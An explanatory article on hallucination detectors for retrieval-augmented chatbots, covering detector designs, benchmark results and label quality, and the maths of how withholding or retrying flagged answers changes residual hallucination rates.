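# Using hallucination detectors to make chatbot answers more faithful, and how to read the resulting hallucination rates

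## What a hallucination detector does inside a chatbot

The chatbots discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies often want a chatbot to answer from particular documents rather than from what the model learned in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents relevant to the user's question, the program adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The chatbot's source consists of these documents and the results of any other tools it has called.

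A chatbot given a good source can still misstate it or add claims it doesn't support. A hallucination detector is a classifier that takes the source and the chatbot's text and estimates whether the source supports the text. Developers use detectors to measure how often a chatbot produces unsupported text and to intervene before the user sees it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

For example, an online shop's support chatbot might use this refund policy as its source: "Customers may return unused items for a full refund. The shop pays refunds to the original payment card. The shop does not refund shipping fees." A customer asks about returning a kettle, and the chatbot replies: "You can return the kettle for a full refund if it is unused. You must send it back within 30 days. The money will go to the card you paid with."

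The policy contains no deadline. The second sentence is therefore a hallucination, which here means content that the source contradicts or does not support.

The 30-day deadline might still be true, since the shop may have put the rule on a page that the search step never fetched. In that case the answer is factual but not faithful. An answer is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is right. A claim is a short statement from the answer that someone could check on its own. An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. If the shop stopped giving full refunds last month and nobody updated the policy, a chatbot that repeats the policy gives an answer that is faithful but not factual.

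Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the difference as two rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it counts as hallucinated only if the reference contradicts a claim or if some specific, checkable claim is false. Both rules give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. Only the faithfulness rule counts a correct answer with a true detail added as hallucinated, which is the case for the kettle answer if the shop really has a 30-day rule.

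The right rule depends on the task. The references that Valjakka and colleagues study are short answer keys to quiz questions, and it would be odd to penalize a model for adding correct information that the key lacks. In a support chat, though, readers can't tell a deadline that the model happened to get right from one it made up. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarization, and it is the target here.

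An answer can also be unfaithful in two ways. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. The 30-day deadline is extrinsic, while "The shop also refunds shipping" would be intrinsic. The difference matters when a program tries to repair the answer, because the source contains a correct version only of the intrinsic error.

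### How the main detectors work

Many detectors grew out of natural language inference, the task of deciding how a statement relates to a text. An entailment classifier takes both and returns the probabilities that the text entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). With the refund policy as the text, "unused items qualify for a full refund" should score high on entailment, "the shop refunds shipping" high on contradiction, and "customers have 30 days" high on neutral. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) merges contradiction and neutral into one label, "unsupported", which fits the definition of hallucination used here. When there are several documents, its system counts a sentence as supported if any one document supports it. A sentence that needs facts from two documents would therefore be marked unsupported unless the developer joins the documents first.

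Scoring a whole answer in one go has an obvious weakness, which is that one bad sentence can disappear among several good ones. So many systems split the answer into claims and check each. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, have an LLM list the claims, with instructions to copy them exactly even where they look implausible. (A model free to paraphrase might quietly correct the error and so hide it from the checker.) Their program then cuts the source into pieces at five sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths, and runs an entailment classifier on every pairing of a claim with a piece. The score of a claim is

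highest entailment probability over all pieces − highest contradiction probability over all pieces.

In the worked example, a summary of a news story claims that a mayor opposed a rail extension. The strongest support for the claim anywhere in the story scores 0.18, while the sentence in which the mayor praises the extension has a contradiction probability of 0.86, so the claim's score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68.

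The detector then combines the claim scores into one verdict, and the rule it uses can determine whether an invented deadline is caught. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag the answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise they subtract the geometric mean of the claim scores from one and flag the answer if the result is 0.5 or more. Suppose the kettle answer has two well-supported claims that score 0.9 each, and the deadline, which the policy neither supports nor contradicts, scores 0.05. The result is about 0.66, so the answer is flagged. If the same deadline appears in a longer answer with nine claims at 0.9, the result drops to about 0.33 and the answer passes. A rule that used only the lowest claim score would catch both answers, but it would also raise more false alarms.

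Splitting also requires many more checks. In an example from Tang and colleagues, biographies of 110 to 150 words break into 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs of the classifier. They avoid splitting by training their own model to check all the facts in a sentence at once. Splitting can also separate a pronoun from the sentence that explains it. For example, "you must send it back" means little without the earlier sentence about the kettle. Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as the main bottleneck in their system.

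Token-level classifiers don't split the answer. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) takes the source, the question and the answer as one long string and outputs a probability of hallucination for each token of the answer. It merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span, so a user or another program could see "within 30 days" marked and the rest of the sentence left alone. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) adapts an entailment model to score every token for support. When a source is too long for the model, Luna divides it into windows and keeps each token's best score from any window, because the support for the two halves of a sentence may be pages apart. The whole answer gets the score of its least supported token.

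An LLM judge is a language model prompted to detect hallucinations. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one at Microsoft. The program puts each sentence of the answer on its own line, and GPT-4 compares each with the source and gives a reason for any it rejects. If it rejects even one sentence, the whole output is marked as hallucinated. Judges are easy to set up and can catch subtle errors, but they may hallucinate themselves and are expensive to run, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out. Their verdicts also depend heavily on the prompt. A judge asked to find false statements rather than unsupported ones may well accept the 30-day deadline, because many shops have one.

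Probes work on the model's internals. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these as input. The simplest version in Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gives token *i* the probability

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b),

where h_i is the list of activations for that token at one layer of the network, w and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The chatbot has to compute h_i anyway, so the score arrives with the token at almost no extra cost.

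This probe checks factuality. Its training labels come from an LLM that checked names, dates and citations by web search. Other probes check whether the source supports the answer. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that the retrieved documents should influence a supported token more strongly than a hallucinated one, and they also count influence that reaches the token through earlier words in the answer. A company that rents its chatbot model through an outside service usually has no access to the model's activations. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) feed the source and the finished answer to a small open model and use that model's activations instead.

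*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) surveys consistency checks, which don't need a source document. The program asks the model the same question several times and scores how well the answers agree. The score doesn't measure whether a document supports the answer, so a chatbot that invents the same 30-day deadline every time will pass.

Developers can also combine detectors. Wang and colleagues use an entailment classifier, a token-level classifier and a tool that spots names and other entities missing from the source. A set of decision trees then combines their outputs into a single number.

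### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an answer. Some scores measure support, so low values are bad, and others measure hallucination, so high values are bad. In both cases, a stricter threshold flags more answers.

To judge the result, one compares the flags with a careful human check of each answer against its source. Here are invented counts for 200 answers:

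| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16 (caught) | 4 (missed) | 20 |
| Faithful | 18 (false alarms) | 162 (rightly passed) | 180 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of faithful items that the detector passes, here 162 of 180, or 90%. A stricter threshold tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The next section covers how well real detectors do on both.

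Both figures depend on what counts as an item. Suppose a detector passes 95% of faithful claims, and a program flags an answer whenever the detector flags any claim in it. If the errors are independent, an answer made up of ten faithful claims passes only about 60% of the time.

### Four places to act on the score

A detector can come in while the model is still writing, by steering the next token. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, do this by looking ahead. Say the chatbot has written "You can return the kettle for a full refund" and the likeliest next words are "within" and "if". The program finishes the answer both ways, runs the detector on each finished draft, and ranks the two words by

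log P(text so far, including the new word | source) + w × (faithfulness score of the finished draft).

The weight w sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the model's score. "Within" leads to an invented deadline and "if" leads to the condition in the policy, so with a large enough w the program picks "if". The program finishes the whole draft before scoring it because detectors work poorly on fragments. This makes the method slow, since an answer of 60 tokens with five candidates at each step would take 300 drafts. Wan and colleagues offer a way to do this work during training instead, by teaching a second model to imitate the steered output. *Lookback Lens* (2024) describes a coarser form of steering, in which the program samples several short continuations, scores each with a classifier, keeps the best one and continues from there. The classifier's input is the model's attention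 pattern, which is roughly how much weight the model puts on each earlier token as it writes.

Best-of-N selection is simpler. The program generates N complete answers, scores them all and shows the one with the highest score. This requires N times the writing and N checks, but if the hardware can run the copies in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest. The program deletes nothing, but the answer it selects may still lack needed content. A detector that checks only for support can give a high score to an answer that leaves out half of what the customer needed, or even one that misses the question. In an example from *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a chatbot asked for the capital of Japan replies that London is the capital of the UK. Its source supports that statement, so AWS scores relevance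 separately. Selection also doesn't help if all N candidates contain the 30-day deadline.

Withholding means hiding all or part of an answer because the detector flagged it. In the AWS product, the developer sets a minimum grounding score, say 0.7, and the system replaces any answer below it with a fixed message. This adds the time of one detector run, but to be safe the program has to hold the answer until the check finishes, so the user no longer sees text appear as the model writes it. AWS warns that in streaming mode a user may receive an entire irrelevant answer before the system flags it. A probe can act sooner because it scores each token as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues show a system that stops mid-answer when the probe's score gets too high.

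The bigger drawback of withholding answers is lost content. Withholding lowers coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer. If the chatbot withholds the kettle reply, the customer also loses two correct statements about her refund, and Microsoft notes in its product guide that most ungrounded outputs contain some grounded content too. False alarms add to the loss. The stricter of AWS's two settings lowers the score even for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Deleting only the flagged claim keeps more of the answer, but it needs a detector that works on claims or spans, and the deletion has to cover the right words. If the chatbot deletes only "within 30 days", the customer still reads "You must send it back", with no hint that a time limit was in question.

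To rewrite a flagged answer, the program gives an LLM the source, the answer and the flagged passages, and asks for a corrected version. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a support chatbot quotes an interest rate of 5% when its source has 4.5%, and the service corrects the figure. Rewriting takes another LLM call, but only for flagged answers, so most users notice no difference while a few wait much longer. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that has the LLM reason at length and rewrite the full text, and a shorter one that has it change only the flagged sentences.

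The interest rate is easy to correct because the source contains the right value. The source gives no deadline, so a good rewriter has to drop the sentence with the invented one or tell the customer that the policy gives no time limit. A poor rewriter may replace 30 days with some other number. The rewrite also comes from a language model, and Wang and colleagues run their detectors again on it before it goes out.

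## How well detectors agree with human labels

Researchers test a detector by collecting text that language models wrote from a source, having people mark the hallucinations, and counting how often the detector's labels match theirs. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran many detectors on four such test sets: RAGTruth, AggreFact, TofuEval and FaithBench. No existing method averaged 78%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Newer detectors do better on some of this data, but flaws in the tests can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

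### How researchers built the four test sets

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave 2,965 tasks to each of six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news stories, or wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from structured Yelp data. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each of the 17,790 responses, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans. In the final labels, 43% of the responses contain at least one hallucination. Under the strict labeling rule, a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counted as a hallucination if the data didn't mention payment, even though the claim might be true. Niu and colleagues tagged such cases so that other researchers could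 treat them differently.

AggreFact combines older collections of labelled summaries under one labelling scheme. Tamber and colleagues use only the summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS. These models predate ChatGPT, and their errors may be easier to spot than those of current chatbots. *TofuEval* (2024) contains summaries of dialogues by GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models, each focused on a given topic. A paid team in the United States labelled these summaries, and the comparison uses only the ones about meetings.

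For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately looked for hard cases. They started with summaries that the AI company Vectara had collected to rank chatbots, with ten models summarizing each passage. They ran five popular detectors on these summaries and kept the 115 passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten. Their reasoning was that programs can already find the obvious hallucinations, so the annotators' time should go to the rest. After they removed garbled passages, 66 remained in the first version, and the version that Tamber and colleagues use has 75. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, chose among four labels:

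- "consistent": the passage supports the summary
- "benign": a clear addition, but one that common sense or world knowledge supports
- "questionable": people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination
- "unwanted": a clear hallucination that isn't benign

Choosing passages this way makes low scores almost inevitable. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. This limit doesn't apply to detectors outside the original five, but they tend to do poorly on the same summaries. Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

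### The 2025 comparison

Here are some of the stronger results from Tamber and colleagues, in balanced accuracy (%). HHEM is Vectara's small classifier, and the MiniCheck model here has 7 billion parameters.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth (summaries) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
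| o3-mini, same prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| o3-mini, prompt from Google's FACTS benchmark | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| MiniCheck, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

GPT-4o had the best average. No detector scored above 69% on FaithBench, even though Tamber and colleagues used a slightly easier version of the test. They left out the benign and questionable summaries, whereas Bao and colleagues had counted benign ones as faithful and questionable ones as hallucinated.

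Changing o3-mini's prompt also moved its TofuEval score by more than six points. Splitting summaries into claims raised the FaithBench scores of all seven trained classifiers in the comparison (HHEM-2.1-Open went from 53% to 67%) but lowered the AggreFact scores of five of them. A plausible explanation is that FaithBench errors are often small details in otherwise good summaries, which a score for the whole summary can miss.

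### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues also built a stronger judge, called FaithJudge. It is an LLM judge whose prompt contains other summaries of the same article, together with the hallucinations that people marked in them and the labels they chose. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so the judge assesses one with the other nine as examples. With o3-mini as the model, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. These are the counts for all 750 summaries:

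| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The 84% uses only the first and last rows. Sensitivity is 322/396 = 0.81 and specificity is 176/203 = 0.87.

Those two numbers are not reliable estimates of a detector's error rates in a working chatbot. FaithJudge needs human labels on other summaries of the same source, which a support chatbot with a freshly retrieved document doesn't have. Much of its performance depends on these labeled examples, since o3-mini got at most 69% without them, and sensitivity rose as the prompt included more of them. Presumably different models often make the same mistake about the same article, so an error marked in one summary helps the detector find it in another. FaithBench also consists of unusually hard cases,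 so an ordinary detector could do better than this on ordinary answers.

The same judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on how the 151 summaries in the middle rows are classified. Under the faithfulness rule, benign additions are hallucinations. If the questionable summaries count as hallucinated too, sensitivity drops to 394/547, or 0.72. If benign summaries count as faithful and questionable ones as hallucinated, which is how Bao and colleagues scored detectors, sensitivity is 0.78 and specificity is 0.79.

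Sampling error is smaller but not negligible. The standard 95% intervals are about 0.77 to 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.82 to 0.91 for specificity. These intervals are too narrow, because the summaries come from only 75 articles and summaries of the same article resemble each other. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong human labels in FaithBench, so some of the disagreement between the judge and the labels may come from errors in the labels.

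### Newer detectors

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check a claim against a document and explain its verdict. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote explanations for existing training examples, and the researchers removed any example where its verdict was wrong or its explanation didn't help. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for an explanation that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

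The FaithLens paper tested its detector on twelve datasets, including RAGTruth and parts of AggreFact and TofuEval. It measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding hallucinated claims with the F1 for finding faithful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct). FaithLens averaged 86.4%, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 got 86.1%, and GPT-4o, which did best in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, got 76.1%. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and about $15 with GPT-5.2.

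So the 78% ceiling is out of date for three of the four sets, but it's hard to say by how much because Si and colleagues used a different measure and a cleaned version of the data. In the original version, 9.1% of examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, and removing them probably raises every detector's score. The fairest measure of progress is the gap to GPT-4o on the same examples, which averages about ten points. The gap varies a lot from set to set. FaithLens beat GPT-5.2 by 87% to 80% on TofuEval's meetings, but GPT-5.2 led by 89% to 87% on RAGTruth. FaithBench wasn't among the twelve sets, so these results don't show how much better the newer detectors are on cases chosen to be hard.

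In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) present another new detector, which uses a model's activations. Like Singh and colleagues, they run the source, the question and the finished answer through a separate open model. They average its activations at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, and a simple linear classifier turns the average into a probability of hallucination. They trained the classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others.

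When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same open models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the models did much worse than the probes on their activations, and one did worse than chance. The researchers tried only one prompt, though, and a better one might narrow the gap.

### Why a good ranking doesn't settle the error rates

The main measure for Grounding Probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. But a developer who wants to withhold answers based on their scores does need a threshold, and AUROC doesn't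 determine how well a detector performs at that threshold.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different errors. Suppose detector A gives a high score to 60% of the hallucinated answers and the same low score to everything else, while detector B gives a low score to 60% of the faithful answers and the same high score to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. With a threshold between each detector's two scores, A catches 60% of hallucinations and flags no faithful answers, while B catches every hallucination but also flags 40% of the faithful answers. A company that mainly wants to avoid withholding good answers would choose A, and one that can't let a single invented dosage through would choose B.

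The scale of the scores matters too. Halving every score keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag almost nothing.

Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe beat the larger version of LettuceDetect on AUROC (0.894 to 0.864) but had a lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 to 0.792). A weighted average of the two detectors' scores gave the best result on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.924 and an F1 of 0.820, but they chose the weights on the test data. With equal weights, the AUROC hardly changed and the F1 fell to 0.804.

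Even the AUROC of 0.924 slightly overstates how well the detector would work for a company that runs a single chatbot. It was computed on pooled answers from six models, which hallucinated in anywhere from 9% of answers (GPT-4) to 56% (Mistral-7B). A detector can raise its AUROC on such a mixture just by giving higher hallucination scores to the weaker models' answers. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each model and averaged the results, they got 0.896.

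The probe also performed poorly at its default threshold when hallucinations were rare. Its F1 was only 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations. Rarity alone would explain some of the low score. As in the earlier example, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises more false alarms than correct flags when 20 of 200 answers contain hallucinations. If 100 of the 200 did, it would raise 80 correct flags and only 10 false ones. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that anyone whose chatbot hallucinates at a different rate from the RAGTruth models has to set their own threshold.

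### Errors that the labels missed

All of these scores assume that the human labels are right. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++, is a new labelling of 408 RAGTruth responses. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed each response independently, and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. The tenfold rise probably reflects both a stricter standard and errors that the original annotators missed. It also shows that the 92% agreement between the original annotators is weak evidence that their labels are right, since two people can agree on a response in which both missed the same error.

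Missing labels distort a detector's score in two ways. If the detector flags an error that nobody marked, the flag counts as a false alarm. If it misses the error, the miss counts as a correct pass, which overstates the detector's sensitivity.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly all of RAGTruth's test responses, 2,675 of them, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. An LLM first picked out 1,546 responses where its judgment differed from the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed those by hand. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones. They tested several detectors on both relabelled sets:

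| Detector | RAGTruth++: sensitivity | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth-Enhance: sensitivity | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| RT4CHART | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

On RAGTruth++, two well-known detectors missed about three quarters of the hallucinated answers, although their flags were nearly always right. LettuceDetect's results can be roughly compared across the old and new labels. Rathmayr and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.751 for its smaller version on the original test labels, which requires a sensitivity of at least 0.60 even if every flag is correct. Yu and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.55 on nearly the same responses with the new labels.

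RT4CHART is their own detector. An LLM splits the answer into claims and checks each one against overlapping 25-sentence passages from the source, then against the whole source. The program flags the answer if any claim fails. Its lead on RAGTruth-Enhance deserves some suspicion because the people who built the detector also corrected the labels, and they mostly checked responses whose labels an LLM had disputed. Errors that both the original annotators and the LLM missed are still unmarked, although a check of 70 responses that the LLM hadn't disputed found more than 98% of the labels correct. RAGTruth++ is a more independent test. On it, RT4CHART had a sensitivity of 0.72 with GPT-4o mini as its model, and 0.98 with the stronger GLM-4.7, at a precision of 0.81.

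Having an LLM supply all the labels saves money, but it can make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test set of 3,224 answers to questions about documents, some of them very long. An LLM judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 when another LLM's verdicts were used as the correct labels, but only 0.69 against the human labels. The first score was higher because the two LLMs made largely the same mistakes, and each shared mistake was scored as correct.

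### Answers on which people disagree

Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for the clear-cut labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign additions counted as consistent.

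Harmless additions are the hardest to label consistently. If a summary of a story about Paris mentions that Paris is in France, one annotator may see an unsupported claim and another a helpful reminder. The test sets also treat such additions differently. Niu and colleagues count unsupported additions as hallucinations even where they may be true, FaithBench labels harmless ones "benign", and Chen and colleagues label them "supplementary" and count them as faithful. A detector that matches one test set's labels perfectly would therefore lose points on another. FaithJudge also handled these cases poorly, flagging 40% of the benign summaries and passing the rest.

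Long sources make labelling harder still. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, after which an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The final labels therefore combine two to six votes per answer. It would be hard to tell from a single annotator's labels whether a detector is 85% or 95% accurate.

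### Planted errors and unfamiliar sources

Natural hallucinations take a lot of work to find, so some researchers have a model write them on purpose. In HaluEval, a popular test set of this kind, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. These deliberate errors are much easier to detect. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model separately for each test set. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's question-answering part, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. Singh and colleagues found the same gap with detectors built on seven different models. All seven had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, while the best version of each got between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth.

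An experiment by Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, suggests why. They trained an entailment classifier on HaluEval, then tested it with the source removed, leaving only the question and the answer. On question answering, its F1 barely moved, from 0.97 to 0.96, so it can't have been relying much on whether the source supported the answer. More likely, it had learned to recognize ChatGPT's deliberate errors. On summaries, however, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

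Chundru and Biswas then tried the same classifier, with the source restored, on biomedical claims paired with evidence from research papers. Its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, and it marked nearly every claim as hallucinated. The test had only 106 examples, but the drop from 0.98 is too large to be due to chance. A different model, which other researchers had pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.81 after fine-tuning on 484 labelled examples.

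Detectors trained on natural errors also lose accuracy on new data, but less sharply. Singh and colleagues' detectors had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.77 on a dataset they weren't trained on. The researchers attribute the drop to document length, because they had cut training sources to 1,200 characters and the new documents averaged about 3,000. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did well on HaluEval's question answering but scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

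Detectors that had no such cut in training also do worse on longer sources. On TRIVIA+, the plain LLM judge had an F1 of 0.71 when the source was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. The fine-tuned Mistral model fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is less than two pages of text, and a chatbot that retrieves several documents for each question will often exceed it.

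## What theory says about acting on an imperfect detector

A program can use a detector to withhold flagged answers, to ask the chatbot for another answer when one is flagged, or to choose the best-scoring answer from several candidates. The number of hallucinations that still reach the user depends on which method the program uses as well as on the detector. Most of the theory comes from work on maths and coding problems, where researchers call the detector a verifier and want it to recognize correct answers. The formulas carry over to faithfulness because they only assume that each answer is either good or bad, but the numbers measured on maths and coding problems may not apply.

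### What withholding leaves behind

Let p be the true rate of hallucinated answers before filtering, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Hallucinated answers that the detector misses make up a share p(1 − Se) of all answers, and faithful answers that pass make up (1 − p)Sp. If the program withholds everything else, the residual rate is

p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp].

Suppose p is 10%, and take Se = 0.81 and Sp = 0.87, the values for FaithJudge on FaithBench. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are hallucinated, and the program withholds 81 of them and shows 19. It also withholds 117 of the 900 faithful answers and shows 783. Users see 802 answers, and 2.4% of them are hallucinated. The program withholds 19.8% of all answers, and 59% of the withheld answers are faithful.

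The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds of hallucinated to faithful answers were 100 to 900, and afterwards they are 19 to 783. Withholding always multiplies the odds by (1 − Se)/Sp, which is 0.22 here, so this detector cuts any low hallucination rate to a bit over a fifth of what it was. Specificity hardly affects the residual rate. Raising it from 0.87 to 0.97 would lower the rate only from 2.4% to 2.1%, but it would reduce the share of answers withheld from 20% to 11%. Conformal methods choose the threshold to give a statistical guarantee.

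The formula is Bayes' rule, so it is exact if Se and Sp describe the detector's performance on this chatbot's answers. Se and Sp measured on another chatbot can mislead. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on a set of programming tasks and found that better models' wrong programs were harder to catch. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If hallucination detectors have the same problem, switching to a better chatbot may lower the residual hallucination rate by less than expected. For example, if a new model halves the hallucination rate to 5% but the detector's sensitivity falls to 0.60 because the errors are subtler, the residual rate is still 2.4%.

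Re-tuning the threshold might help. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models, which are classifiers that score each answer. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

### Retrying until an answer passes

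Withholding flagged answers leaves a fifth of questions unanswered. The alternative is to discard each flagged answer and have the chatbot try again until an answer passes. If every question had the same 10% risk of a hallucination, retrying would be better than withholding, because the hallucination rate among the answers shown would still be 2.4% and every question would get an answer.

But some questions are much harder than others. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are hard, with an 82% error rate, perhaps because the source only hints at the answer. The average is still 10%. On a hard question, 18% of the chatbot's answers are faithful, and the detector passes 87% of those, or 15.7% of all answers to that question. It also passes 19% of the 82% that are hallucinated, or 15.6% of all answers. So about half of the passing answers to hard questions are hallucinated.

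A program that withholds flagged answers leaves most hard questions unanswered. A program that keeps retrying eventually answers all of them, and gets half of them wrong. On easy questions only 0.4% of passing answers are wrong, so the overall residual rate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.4%. Here is what happens to 1,000 questions:

| What the program does | Questions answered | Wrong answers shown | Residual rate |
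|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Withholds flagged answers | 802 | 19 | 2.4% |
| Retries once, then withholds | 934 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Retries up to twice, then withholds | 965 | 38 | 3.9% |
| Retries until an answer passes | 1,000 | 54 | 5.4% |

With unlimited retrying, the chatbot answers 198 more questions than it does with withholding, but 35 of those extra answers are wrong. This 18% error rate is higher than the chatbot's error rate with no detector.

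This is because a flag is evidence that the question is hard, as well as that the answer is wrong. Hard questions make up 10% of all questions, but 35% of those whose first answer was flagged and 72% of those whose first two answers were flagged. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer on each successive attempt. The share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 2.4% on the first attempt to 8.5% on the second, 24% on the third and 41% on the fourth.

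Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a formula that shows how much retrying helps on a single question. If q is the error rate on that question and s is the share of answers to it that pass, the error rate after retrying is

q × [1 − (1 − q)J/s], where J = Se + Sp − 1.

J, known as Youden's index, is 0 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Here it is 0.68. Retrying removes 78% of the errors on easy questions but only 39% on hard ones. It takes 1/s attempts on average, which is 1.2 for an easy question and 3.2 for a hard one.

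These calculations assume that each attempt at a question is independent and has the same chance of producing a hallucination. They also assume that the detector's verdict depends only on whether the answer is hallucinated, so each new hallucination has an independent 19% chance of getting through, regardless of the question's difficulty.

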